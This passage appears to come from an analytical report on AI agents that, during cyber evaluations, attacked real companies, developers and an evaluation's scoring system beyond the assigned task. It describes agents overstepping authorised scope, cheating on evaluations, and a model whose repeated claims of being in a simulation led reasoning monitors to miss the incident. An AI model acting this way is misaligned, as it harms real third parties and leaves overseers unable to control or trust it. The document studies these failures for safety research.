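In the incidents that AISI and Anthropic have analysed, the harmful actions were a by-product of an assigned task. AISI concluded that its agents took these actions to solve the challenge. Some of the prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution, but in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of scope. METR reached a similar view of the Hugging Face attack, where the main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked rather than to steal the answers.

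Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to conceal evidence. It did find what it calls recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to finish a task) and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite strong signs that it wasn't. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence, the model more readily acknowledged that it might cause real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

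The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the internet was real, but its stopping may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's replays.

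It is hard to establish what the agents believed. Anthropic first said that its models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation, but later softened that claim. In AISI's tests, one Mythos 5 agent reasoned that GitHub, which hosted the project it was attacking, was probably real. But it still seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

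If the harmful aim was a by-product of the assigned task, the agent poses a different threat from a patient AI. It doesn't weigh its odds of success against the value of waiting, and it has little reason to continue once the task is over. None of these cases was a sustained campaign towards a catastrophic aim, and they are weak evidence about whether an AI would begin one. They do show that agents can pursue a harmful course for tens of hours, although these agents had a reason to continue because they were still working on their assigned task.

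By-product aims could also be much more common than misaligned aims that an AI forms in training, because any difficult task can produce one. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Most cheating harms nobody, but an agent willing to attack a test's scoring system may also attack other systems if it is accidentally given internet access. Such an attack could do irreversible harm even if the agent only wanted a high score.

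These findings cover only behaviour that people detected. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its three main incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation.
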